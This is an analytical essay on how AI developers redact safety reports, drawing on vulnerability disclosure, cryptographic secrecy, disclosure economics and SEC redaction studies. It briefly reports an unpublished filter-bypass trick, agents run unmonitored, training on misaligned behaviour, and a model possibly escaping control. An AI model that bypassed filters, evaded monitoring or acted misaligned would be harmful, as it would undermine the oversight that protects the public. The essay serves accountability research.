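Trial results rarely help anyone hurt people, so drug regulators mostly have to weigh commercial harm and patients' privacy. The EMA's test would therefore suit the commercial redactions in an AI safety report. A developer would have to justify each redaction by a specific, foreseeable harm and could not remove a whole page to hide one figure. In August 2026 Anthropic blacked out an incident completely, and that redaction would probably have failed the test if the reason for it was commercial. The test doesn't suit the redaction of a method for defeating a biology filter, because publishing the method might do little economic harm to the company but great harm to the public.

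The comparison between drug companies and AI developers is imperfect even for commercial secrets. A drug company that publishes its trial results usually still has a patent, and for several years the law stops rivals from relying on its data to get their own versions approved. An AI developer has no similar protection for most training methods, so a rival could use a published method immediately. This is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold test scores and accounts of incidents, which are more like trial results than instructions for making a drug.

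The EU's AI Office could easily copy Lurie's study, because it receives developers' risk reports and can read their public versions. Its staff could split both versions into separate statements and publish the share of safety concerns that each developer left out of its public version, without disclosing the concerns themselves. California's emergency office couldn't make as good a comparison, because it receives only summaries.

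Yale's secure system would work for some kinds of AI evidence but not others. A researcher can't memorise the records of several thousand patients, so preventing downloads protects them fairly well. The same is true of long logs and the data behind METR's estimate of research speed, which a developer could let outside economists analyse through such a system. But a researcher could remember a two-sentence trick for getting past a filter without downloading it.

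## How security flaws are disclosed before and after they are fixed

A trick for getting past an AI model's filter is more like a software flaw than a trial result, because the developer can often repair the filter. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first, give it time to write a patch, and then publish the details. They call this coordinated disclosure.

### Report, repair, publish

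CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to two questions that the finder of a flaw keeps asking: what to do with the information, and who else to tell. CERT/CC is an American coordination centre that has handled such reports since 1988. A simple case has four steps:

1. The finder privately sends the vendor, the company that makes the software, a description of the flaw and instructions for reproducing it.
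2. The vendor confirms the flaw, writes a patch and tests it.
3. The vendor releases the patch and users install it.
4. The finder publishes the details, so that users can check whether they are protected and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

If the vendor doesn't reply, the finder can ask CERT/CC for help. According to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC staff try to verify the report and may turn it down because the flaw is minor or they lack time. If they accept it, they contact the vendor. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication for 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists.

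Other organisations allow different periods. Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. Anthropic has also allowed 90 days for the flaws its models find, but its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the period for reports sent on or after January 1, 2027.

| Who sets the date | Time before publication | What can change it |
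|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Active attacks, an unusually serious or trivial threat, or a flaw that requires changing an established standard |
| Project Zero | 90 days, or 30 days after a patch if one arrives in time | A much shorter limit if attackers already use the flaw |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, or sooner if a patch comes out | 7 days if attackers already use the flaw, and 14 extra days if a repair is under way |

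Disclosure dates are fixed mainly because vendors may otherwise do nothing. Repairs cost money, and customers don't complain about a flaw they haven't heard of. RCE Security sets a first deadline of only 14 days in its *Disclosure Policy* because, in its experience, a vendor that hasn't answered by then almost never will.

Secrecy also protects users less as time passes. Suppose somebody else has a 5% chance of finding the same flaw each month. The chance that nobody else has found it is about 86% after three months (0.95³) and 54% after a year. Users who know about a flaw can at least switch off the affected feature.

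When CERT/CC adopted its 45-day limit on keeping flaws secret in 2000, it said the aim was to balance the public's need to know against vendors' need for time, Government Technology reported. It also said it would still not publish exploits, the programs that carry out an attack, so some details of how to use a flaw could stay secret after the deadline.

If a disclosure deadline passes without a patch, publishing the flaw helps attackers. The finder has to accept this now and then, or vendors will stop taking deadlines seriously.

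Anthropic's new deadlines are shortest for the most dangerous flaws. Severe flaws attract the most attackers, and AI tools have made it faster for other people to find the same ones. Shorter deadlines for these flaws make sense only because a patch can remove the danger.

### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it tells the public about a flaw within roughly a week of reporting it to the vendor. It names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, explained that a vendor's patch often goes first to other companies that build its code into their own products. Users are safe only once these companies have passed the patch on and they have installed it. An early notice lets these companies ask about the flaw sooner.

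The trial was still running in November 2026. A typical entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks that the team reported on October 30, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings about the trial. The notice puts pressure on the vendor, but it doesn't tell users what to do. The risk is small for a product like macOS, which has so much code that knowing the product's name hardly helps an attacker find the flaw. It would be larger for a program with a few thousand lines.

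### What regulators keep confidential

Companies also have to report attacks to governments, mostly in confidence. A 2022 US law requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write rules under which companies in critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and health care, must report a serious attack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. The law exempts these reports from public records requests and generally stops regulators from punishing a company for what they learned only from its report. The public gets quarterly summaries without company names.

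The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers manufacturers of hardware and software, came into force in December 2024. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* notes that its reporting duties start 21 months later, in September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final one within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them on to other countries' teams, but it can delay this if sharing them would create a security risk. In 2023, dozens of security experts warned lawmakers that a government store of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target for hackers and spies.

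Both laws protect the company that reports but do much less for a customer who wants to know which companies are careless. A dispute over American electricity companies shows how hard that information is to get.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes cybersecurity rules for the power grid and proposes fines, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviews. For years the public versions of the penalty notices described the violations but hid the company's name. Michael Mabee, who campaigns for better protection of the grid, requested the names under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2018 FERC told him that the company fined $2.7 million for exposing sensitive data was Pacific Gas and Electric. Early in 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations, again without naming the company, which journalists soon identified as Duke Energy.

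In August 2019 staff at FERC and NERC proposed a compromise in which each notice would have a public cover letter giving the company's name, the rules it had broken and the size of the penalty, while the details would stay secret. Electricity companies objected that the names would direct attackers to weak targets. In September 2020 the staff dropped the proposal and decided to keep the whole notice confidential, relying on a 2015 law that protects sensitive information about the grid. Requesters had previously obtained some of the companies' names, but after this decision the public could no longer see even the redacted notices.

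The companies' objection was reasonable for notices that described a weakness in detail, because naming the company would tell attackers where to use it. The objection was much weaker for the proposed cover letter, particularly when the company had already corrected the violation. A regulator could have published each name after confirming the repair, as in coordinated disclosure.

### Anthropic's ledger and the missing fixes

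Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models found in open-source software follows the same sequence of private report, repair and publication, on a much larger scale. The ledger's hash commitments prevent the company from changing an entry without detection, but they don't ensure that anyone repairs the flaws.

Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those, according to Anthropic. The company calls human review the slowest part of the process. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered maintainers, the often unpaid programmers who look after open-source projects, a way to get scans directly.

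*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the security firm VulnCheck found 5,276 ledger entries to be real and distinct. Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and had not yet reported the remaining 193. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates and 419 were withdrawn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since early September.

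The figure of 217 probably understates how many flaws maintainers have patched. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German comparison of the two sets of numbers, notes that the ledger listed only 217 of the 629 flaws with known patches as "fixed". It adds that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. Two months earlier, in September, 421 flaws had known patches and 202 of them were listed as fixed, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Maintainers had therefore patched about 208 more flaws in two months, although the number listed as fixed rose by only 15. Anthropic had also added more than 60% of the ledger's entries during those two months, so many maintainers probably still had time left to patch their flaws.

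Even the more generous figure is low. When the ledger opened on May 22, Anthropic had already reported 1,596 flaws. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that first group, more than 900 were still unpatched over five months later, not counting any Anthropic has since withdrawn or marked as duplicates. The usual 90-day deadline had passed in August. VulnCheck complained in June that Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its deadlines, which weakens the pressure a fixed date is supposed to create.

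Maintainers may not be able to respond to more pressure, though. The curl project, whose software many other programs use to transfer data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic by early November. It rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. This doesn't contradict the 94.2%, which covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, but curl still had to read all 25. From January, maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 to fix the worst flaws. Anthropic promises to send reports at a pace each project can manage. If it doesn't, it will end up publishing flaws that nobody has had time to fix.

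VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. Reporting the flaws privately may have given people time to install patches, or most of the flaws may never have been useful to attackers.

### The unpublished cryptographic discoveries

Some flaws are in mathematics, so no vendor can patch them. Much of the internet's encryption relies on calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly. If someone finds a faster way, everyone has to switch to a different method. Governments were already planning to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

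On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies didn't name the methods and said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. But the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the switch, Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He had learned of it through classified channels and told reporters to ask the NSA why the details were secret, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

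In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies won't publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private discussions had been going on since the summer and that the government had asked the companies to pause this research. The companies had not cracked the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, a form of regulation that the public knew little about.

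The case for withholding the method is strong, partly because a 90-day deadline would run out years before most organisations could switch. A June executive order gives US agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to the new methods for encryption keys, until 2031 to do the same for digital signatures, and until 2035 to move everything else. Even Anthropic and OpenAI need until the first half of 2027. CERT/CC's policy allows exceptions where a repair means changing an established standard. Switching can't protect messages that spies have already copied and stored, so publishing the method could do harm even after everyone has switched.

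The case for hiding which methods are affected is weaker. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian describes how people guessed which ones they were. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised assuming that the two most common kinds of encryption were affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on a widely used family of elliptic curves. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the announcement. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline.

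Naming the method would also help attackers, because a rival that knows an attack exists knows where to look. But attackers, like Valsorda, can read the NSA's guidance. The guidance is poor evidence of a flaw, because the methods it tells operators to remove aren't approved for the government's most sensitive networks. Ordinary companies may therefore prepare for the wrong problem. Officials could have given operators most of what they needed by naming the affected methods and a date to stop using them, much as Project Zero names a product and a deadline.

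The unpublished discoveries also lack outside checking. Before publishing separate research on a newer kind of cryptography on November 30, Anthropic showed the results to a panel of independent cryptographers, who assessed them publicly. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the unpublished discoveries have had to promise secrecy. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on mathematics. A code-breaking agency also has an interest in keeping such flaws secret, so it shouldn't be the only judge of when to publish them.

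### Deadlines for AI safety reports

In coordinated disclosure, the finder usually sets the date for publishing a flaw, and the vendor has to fix it by then. An AI developer that tests its own model is both finder and vendor, so nobody can hold it to a deadline. Outside testers could set one if their contracts let them publish a weakness after a fixed date, even if the developer objects.

Whether a deadline makes sense depends on what would end the danger.

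| Withheld detail | What would end the danger | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A trick that beats the filter on a model the developer hosts | Repairing the filter, often within days | After the repair, or on a fixed date |
| A trick that works on a downloadable model | Nothing, for copies people already have | Only if defenders gain more than attackers |
| An attack on widely used cryptography | Replacing it, over several years | After the switch, and once old messages no longer matter |
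| Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen | A good vaccine or treatment, which may never exist | Not on any fixed date |
| A method that would speed up rivals' research | Rivals discovering it themselves | After a regular review finds that they have |

Only the first row closely resembles an ordinary software flaw. A developer that cites security practice to justify withholding something in the other rows should also explain why it can't set a date for disclosure, because secrecy about security flaws is supposed to be temporary.

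Developers could adopt this kind of early notice more widely. In a system card, a developer could disclose that it knows of one unrepaired weakness in its safeguards, when it learned of it, and when it expects to publish more. The notice would have to be vaguer than Project Zero's list, because "the biology filter on this model" gives an attacker a far smaller area to search than "macOS Frameworks". Customers and regulators would still learn that the safeguards had a known gap and how long it had been open. Anthropic already publishes dated entries for unrepaired flaws in other people's software and could do the same for its own safeguards.

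## Judging whether withholding protects the public or hides a weak assessment

A developer can announce an unrepaired weakness in its own filter, but most developers keep the option of saying nothing, so outsiders have to guess why something is missing. Economists have a fairly exact theory of how to guess, developed for companies that sell goods or shares.

### Why silence is usually bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, explained why buyers should assume the worst about a seller who keeps quiet. Suppose 100 developers have each written a safety report, with ratings spread evenly from 0 (very alarming) to 100 (very reassuring). Each developer can publish its report or keep it private, but can't falsify it. If nobody published, the public would assume the reports averaged 50, so developers above 50 would do better to publish. The public would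 then assume the remaining reports averaged 25, so developers above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has no reason to publish, and the public can assume that an unpublished report is very alarming.

The argument relies on assumptions that often don't hold for safety reports. The public has to know that the report exists, publishing has to be free, and people have to notice who stayed silent. For example, while the FDA's rejection letters were secret, drug companies left most of the agency's objections out of their press releases, and investors had no easy way to see what was missing.

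In 1983, Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when publishing harms the publisher, for instance because rivals learn from it. If every developer loses the equivalent of 10 points by publishing, a developer rated x gets x − 10. If everyone below x stays silent, a silent developer gets that group's average, x ÷ 2. The two are equal when x is 20, so developers below 20 stay silent and the public assumes that they average 10. A trade secret is therefore a real but limited excuse, because a developer with an excellent report would publish it despite the loss.

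That reasoning fails if the commercial cost of disclosure rises with the public's need to see the evidence. Data showing that AI has doubled a company's research speed, for example, would worry the public and would probably also be the most useful to rivals.

In 1985 Ronald Dye considered companies that may have nothing to publish. Investors can't distinguish them from companies that are hiding bad news, so they judge silence somewhat less harshly than in Grossman and Milgrom's models, and companies with bad news can benefit from staying silent. Similarly, an AI developer that can't publish because of a secrecy law or a real biological hazard makes it easier for others to hide a weak assessment.

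Dye's argument also gives developers a reason to omit passages rather than redact them. A redaction shows that a passage exists, so readers can be suspicious of it. A developer that leaves the passage out without marking the omission looks the same as one that never had the evidence. Readers who distrust redactions more than smooth summaries therefore reward the less honest method.

### How many silent developers are hiding something

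A small calculation shows how much cover a genuine excuse provides. Suppose that 20 of the 100 developers truly can't publish, whatever their reports contain, so their reports average 50. The other 80 can publish, and will stay silent only if their report rates lower than what the public assumes about silent developers. Call that dividing line x. Of the 80 developers, 0.8x fall below it, and their reports average x ÷ 2. The average for everyone who is silent is therefore:

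(20 × 50 + 0.8x × x ÷ 2) ÷ (20 + 0.8x)

A developer exactly at the cutoff x does equally well by publishing or withholding, so the average for silent developers must equal x. The equation simplifies to x² + 50x = 2,500, so x is about 30.9. About 25 developers (0.8 × 30.9) are withholding alarming reports, and another 20 have a real reason to stay silent, so 55% of the silent developers are hiding something.

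If an outside reviewer reads the private reports and publicly certifies which excuses for withholding detail are genuine, the result depends a lot on how thorough the reviewer is.

| Reviewer | Developers hide if they rate below | Number hiding | Share of all silent developers who are hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 25 | 55% |
| Certifies half of the genuine excuses and no false ones | 25 | 20 | 50% |
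| Certifies every genuine excuse and no false ones | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Certifies every genuine excuse, and a quarter of the false ones | 41 | 8 | 29% |

A reviewer who certifies every genuine excuse and no false ones restores the result of Grossman and Milgrom, because any developer who stays silent without a certificate must be hiding something. If the reviewer has time for only half the genuine excuses, the number of developers hiding something falls only from 25 to 20. The ten honest developers without a certificate end up worse off, because the public now assumes a score of 25 for them instead of 31.

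A reviewer who checks everyone but is sometimes fooled does better. More developers try a false excuse because a certificate is worth having, but three-quarters of those who try fail and must publish. The public should still assume 41 about a certified developer, rather than the 50 that would be right if the reviewer never made mistakes.

The 20% and the even spread are invented. The example also assumes that having an excuse is unrelated to how alarming the report is, which is doubtful for AI because the most capable models give the most hazardous answers in tests. If the developers with a real excuse averaged 30 instead of 50, the dividing line would fall to 21. Only 46% of the silent developers would then be hiding something, but the public would be right to think worse of all of them.

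### What researchers found in redacted contracts

Share markets provide a real-world test of the theory. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose an important contract within four days of signing it. They must also file the contract itself, either then or with their next regular report, according to SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023). A company may black out terms that would cause competitive harm if published, but only if those terms are also too unimportant to affect an investor's decision (legally "immaterial").

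In *Do Companies Redact Material Information from Confidential SEC Filings?*, Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2023) call it "inherently contradictory" to require that redacted text be both useful to rivals and unimportant to investors, since a term that would help a rival is often one that investors would want to know. After companies filed redacted contracts, share prices took significantly longer to absorb the news than after unredacted ones, and insiders, such as executives, traded significantly more of their own company's shares. Some of the redacted text therefore seems to have been important to investors.

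That doesn't show that the hidden news was bad. Bao, Kim and Su (2022), in *Do firms redact information from material contracts to conceal bad news?*, tested this more directly. They couldn't read the missing text, so they looked for other signs that managers knew of bad news. One was unusually heavy short selling, in which traders bet that a share's price will fall. Companies with more of it asked the SEC for more redactions, and the researchers concluded that managers use redaction to conceal bad news.

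Other results fit a more innocent explanation. *Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) found signs that redaction makes shares costlier to trade because people fear dealing with someone better informed. That would happen whether the hidden information was good or bad. Companies that redact their contracts have also tended to gain market share and earn higher stock returns, which would be expected if many of them were protecting something valuable.

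Bao, Gong and Su found both patterns in filings of redacted contracts. Insiders who bought shares after such a filing seemed to be signalling confidence in the company rather than exploiting a secret. Those who sold tended to make larger profits over the next six months, particularly if the company had private bad news or trade secrets.

Some companies may use redactions to hide information from the government. The US tax authority uses companies' public filings and private tax returns to decide which companies to examine. Su found in *Tax-Related Disclosure Costs* that companies facing tougher tax scrutiny were more likely to redact their contracts, and that the link was stronger for those with foreign subsidiaries or uncertain tax positions. An AI developer could similarly say it is keeping information from rivals when it is worried about a regulator seeing it.

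Until April 2019, a company needed the SEC's advance approval to redact a contract. Bao and colleagues warned that removing this requirement could give companies more opportunities to conceal bad news. Thompson and colleagues found that companies redacted more often after the change and that insider trading around redacted contracts became more pronounced, although share prices were no slower to absorb the news. Some of the extra redactions were probably legitimate ones that companies had previously thought too much trouble to request, but the rise in insider trading suggests that others weren't legitimate.

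These studies support the theory's general prediction but don't show what share of redactions hide bad news, because they measure averages over many companies and each sign of bad news is indirect. They also concern a system in which the government forbids companies to redact anything important, and AI developers face no such rule. METR wrote in November that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which a company could hardly do under the SEC's test for contracts.

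### The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report

Outsiders can compare some of the wording in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with what the company wrote in private. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this without qualification. In private, Brinsa reports, the company estimated just under a twofold speedup and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR got 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

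An estimate that close to two leaves it unclear whether the true figure is above or below two. If estimates of this kind typically miss by about 0.3 in either direction, an estimate of 1.97 leaves about a 46% chance that the true figure exceeds two. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance somewhat. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have put the chance at 10% or less.

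The number two mattered because Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration uses it. Mowshowitz quotes the report's list of protections that the company planned to finish by the time its models reached that threshold. They include ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and complete logs of critical AI development that AI systems would search for problems. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic wasn't close to completing the whole list. A company in that position would find it convenient for its models to fall just below the threshold.

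The omission might also be innocent. An editor might have cut the caveat as fussy, because the difference between 1.97 and 2.03 is trivial next to the change the threshold is meant to signal. Anthropic describes the threshold as a "potential early warning" of a much larger change, in which AI-driven progress compounds until a single year brings the equivalent of a thousand-fold to ten-billion-fold increase in computing power.

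Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the omission. The same report gave exact scores on CoBench, a test that measures how many of Anthropic's past research problems a model can diagnose. An unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The report also gave 85% as the score that Anthropic thinks would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. If the company could publish those figures, it's hard to see why "just under two" was too sensitive.

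The report also includes much that a company trying to look good would have left out. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with Anthropic raising its rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic disclosed that it had put grading pressure on its models' written reasoning, trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. It also admitted that its February assessment on biological weapons had been too low.

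Those admissions make it less likely that the company was systematically concealing bad news. They are weaker evidence about the sentence on research speed, because that sentence concerned a commitment. A company can volunteer embarrassing facts that don't oblige it to act and still soften a fact that does.

METR, which read the private version and much other internal data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, though it thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Leaving out the caveat made an uncertain judgement about Anthropic's own rule look settled, but as far as anyone outside the company can tell, it did not conceal a dangerous model. The omission was a less serious fault than some readers inferred from the heading "mostly redacted".

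Mowshowitz applied a version of Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning to the rest of the report. Mowshowitz assumed that Anthropic had published its best arguments for low risk, had expected better ones, and so became modestly less confident that the risk was low. This reasoning is sound for a complete report but less reliable for a redacted one, because some of the best arguments may have been redacted, as METR's favourable verdict on the February-to-August evidence partly suggests.

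### A weak assessment with nothing blacked out

An assessment can be weak even when nobody disputes a redaction. In the section on automated research in its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. The section had no specific redactions for METR to judge, but METR still found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion.

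The problems METR found were ordinary scientific ones. METR objected that the staff survey was small and coarse, and that the argument considered only full automation and overlooked that AI might greatly speed up AI research before then. Anthropic had also summarized the survey wrongly by counting one missing answer as a "no".

One answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 15 researchers whether a model could soon replace a junior colleague, and reports that none said yes. Even if 18% of all its researchers would have said yes, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵), so the result can't rule out a sizeable minority. If one of the 15 never answered, that person might have been the only yes. Readers can do this arithmetic only if the company publishes how many people it asked and how many replied.

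METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low because of what it had learned since Opus 4.6 came out. Its own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated such a field.

The conclusion was therefore right, but the report hadn't established it. A developer that reaches correct conclusions on poor evidence may be lucky, or its staff may know more than they wrote down. Either way, the public has little reason to trust its next conclusion, which will be about a more capable model.

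METR also published two reviews, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. It advised readers to rely on the original review. This kept the criticism on record even if Anthropic fixed the text, and it showed readers what the company had considered good enough to publish.

### How checkable the developers' policies are

Vague wording can prevent outsiders from checking a developer as effectively as a redaction can. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, measured this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* by scoring the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

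Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score 51%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and rating them | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding who is responsible and who checks | 20% | 75% |

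The gap in the last row is the most telling, because companies already know how to appoint an internal auditor, yet seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The low top score on analysing risks is easier to excuse, since even the best company hadn't worked out how to do much of it. Companies may not yet know, for example, how to measure the chance that a model escapes control.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development. Some measured their risk relative to competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards without any company breaking its policy. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

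The scores measure only what a company has written down, so a careful company with a thin policy would do badly. They record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. SaferAI also helped to design the approach to risk management behind the criteria, which would naturally tend to favour the practices it recommends. Several companies, including Anthropic, have since rewritten their policies, so the ranking is out of date even if the kinds of vagueness it identified remain.

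The study covers policies, not the reports that companies write under them, but the reports have similar gaps. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion. A company can therefore redact nothing and still omit the information readers need to tell whether it broke its own rule.

### Signs a reader can look for

Readers can't see what a company has redacted, but companies with good reasons for redacting tend to behave differently from those without. These differences are only clues, because each could have an innocent explanation.

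One clue is whether the company gives a specific reason for each cut, because readers can test a specific reason. For example, "This passage names a pathogen" makes sense in a section on biology but would look odd in one on staff surveys. The 2025 pilot risk report gave two possible reasons for all its redactions, so nobody could test either. A company may have a legitimate reason to be vague, since a precise description can reveal the secret. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe for that reason, but it still listed the missing evidence by topic. If a company can't do even that for a long report, the most likely explanations are haste and cautious lawyers, followed by concealment.

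Readers can also check whether the report includes a statement on how the missing text affects its conclusions, and who made that statement. When a company calls its own redactions unimportant, it is making the same claim that listed companies had to make about their contracts, and the share-trading studies suggest that some of those companies were wrong. The statement means more from a reviewer who read the full text, as in METR's report on four companies. If there is no statement, the reason may only be that nobody thought to ask, or that the drafters knew the subject too well to tell which details an outsider would need.

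An independent reader is the closest thing to the certifying reviewer in the worked example, which shows why it matters how much that reader saw. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review of part of the August report "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version, so they could judge how the public version differed from it but not whether both had left something out. The METR team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic could do more. A company with no outside reader may be small, may not have found anyone both qualified and secure, or may hold material that the law forbids it to share. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can't plausibly use the first two explanations, because they have already given METR access.

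Setting a date to reconsider the secrecy commits a company to reviewing its decision, not to publishing the details. A company protecting a real secret therefore has little to lose by setting one, unlike a company hiding an embarrassment, which would prefer that nobody look again. But most companies probably haven't set a date simply because no law or customer has asked them to.

The last clue is whether the redactions fall mainly on unfavourable results. It is the most informative clue and the hardest to check, because only someone with the full text can count how many of the redacted findings are unfavourable. A reviewer could do so without revealing what was withheld. Suppose a report contains 40 findings, ten of them unfavourable, and the company redacted eight. If it had chosen them regardless of whether they were favourable, the chance that six or more of the eight were unfavourable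 would be only about one in 800.

Redacting mostly bad news can be innocent. In a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, the model's successes are the bad news and contain the hazardous answers, so an honest company would redact mostly those. It would have no such reason to redact mostly bad news from a staff survey, an account of an incident or an estimate of research speed. Reviewers should therefore count redactions separately for each kind of evidence. Redacting for commercial reasons creates a similar pattern in estimates of research speed, though, because the figures that most alarm the public may also be the ones rivals most want.

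Outsiders without access can do a rougher version by waiting. When a company later releases more, or an outside body publishes its own figures, readers can check whether the new information makes the earlier report look better or worse. The private wording of the August report had both effects. The possibility of exceeding two made the published sentence look overconfident, while Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high supported that sentence. If later additions nearly always make a company look worse, readers should give its next redaction less benefit of the doubt.

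The clues often share a cause, so counting each one separately can overstate the evidence. Suppose the chance that a company is hiding something starts at 55%, as in the worked example, and that a company that is hiding something is twice as likely as an honest one to give no reasons, twice as likely to make no statement about importance, and twice as likely to set no review date. If these failures were independent, a company with all three would have a 91% chance of hiding something. But an honest company that ran out of time before a release would also fail on all three. If the failures always occurred together, they would count as a single clue, and the chance would be 71%. A reader who can ask the company one question should ask for whichever item is easiest to supply, because a rushed company can provide it the following week.
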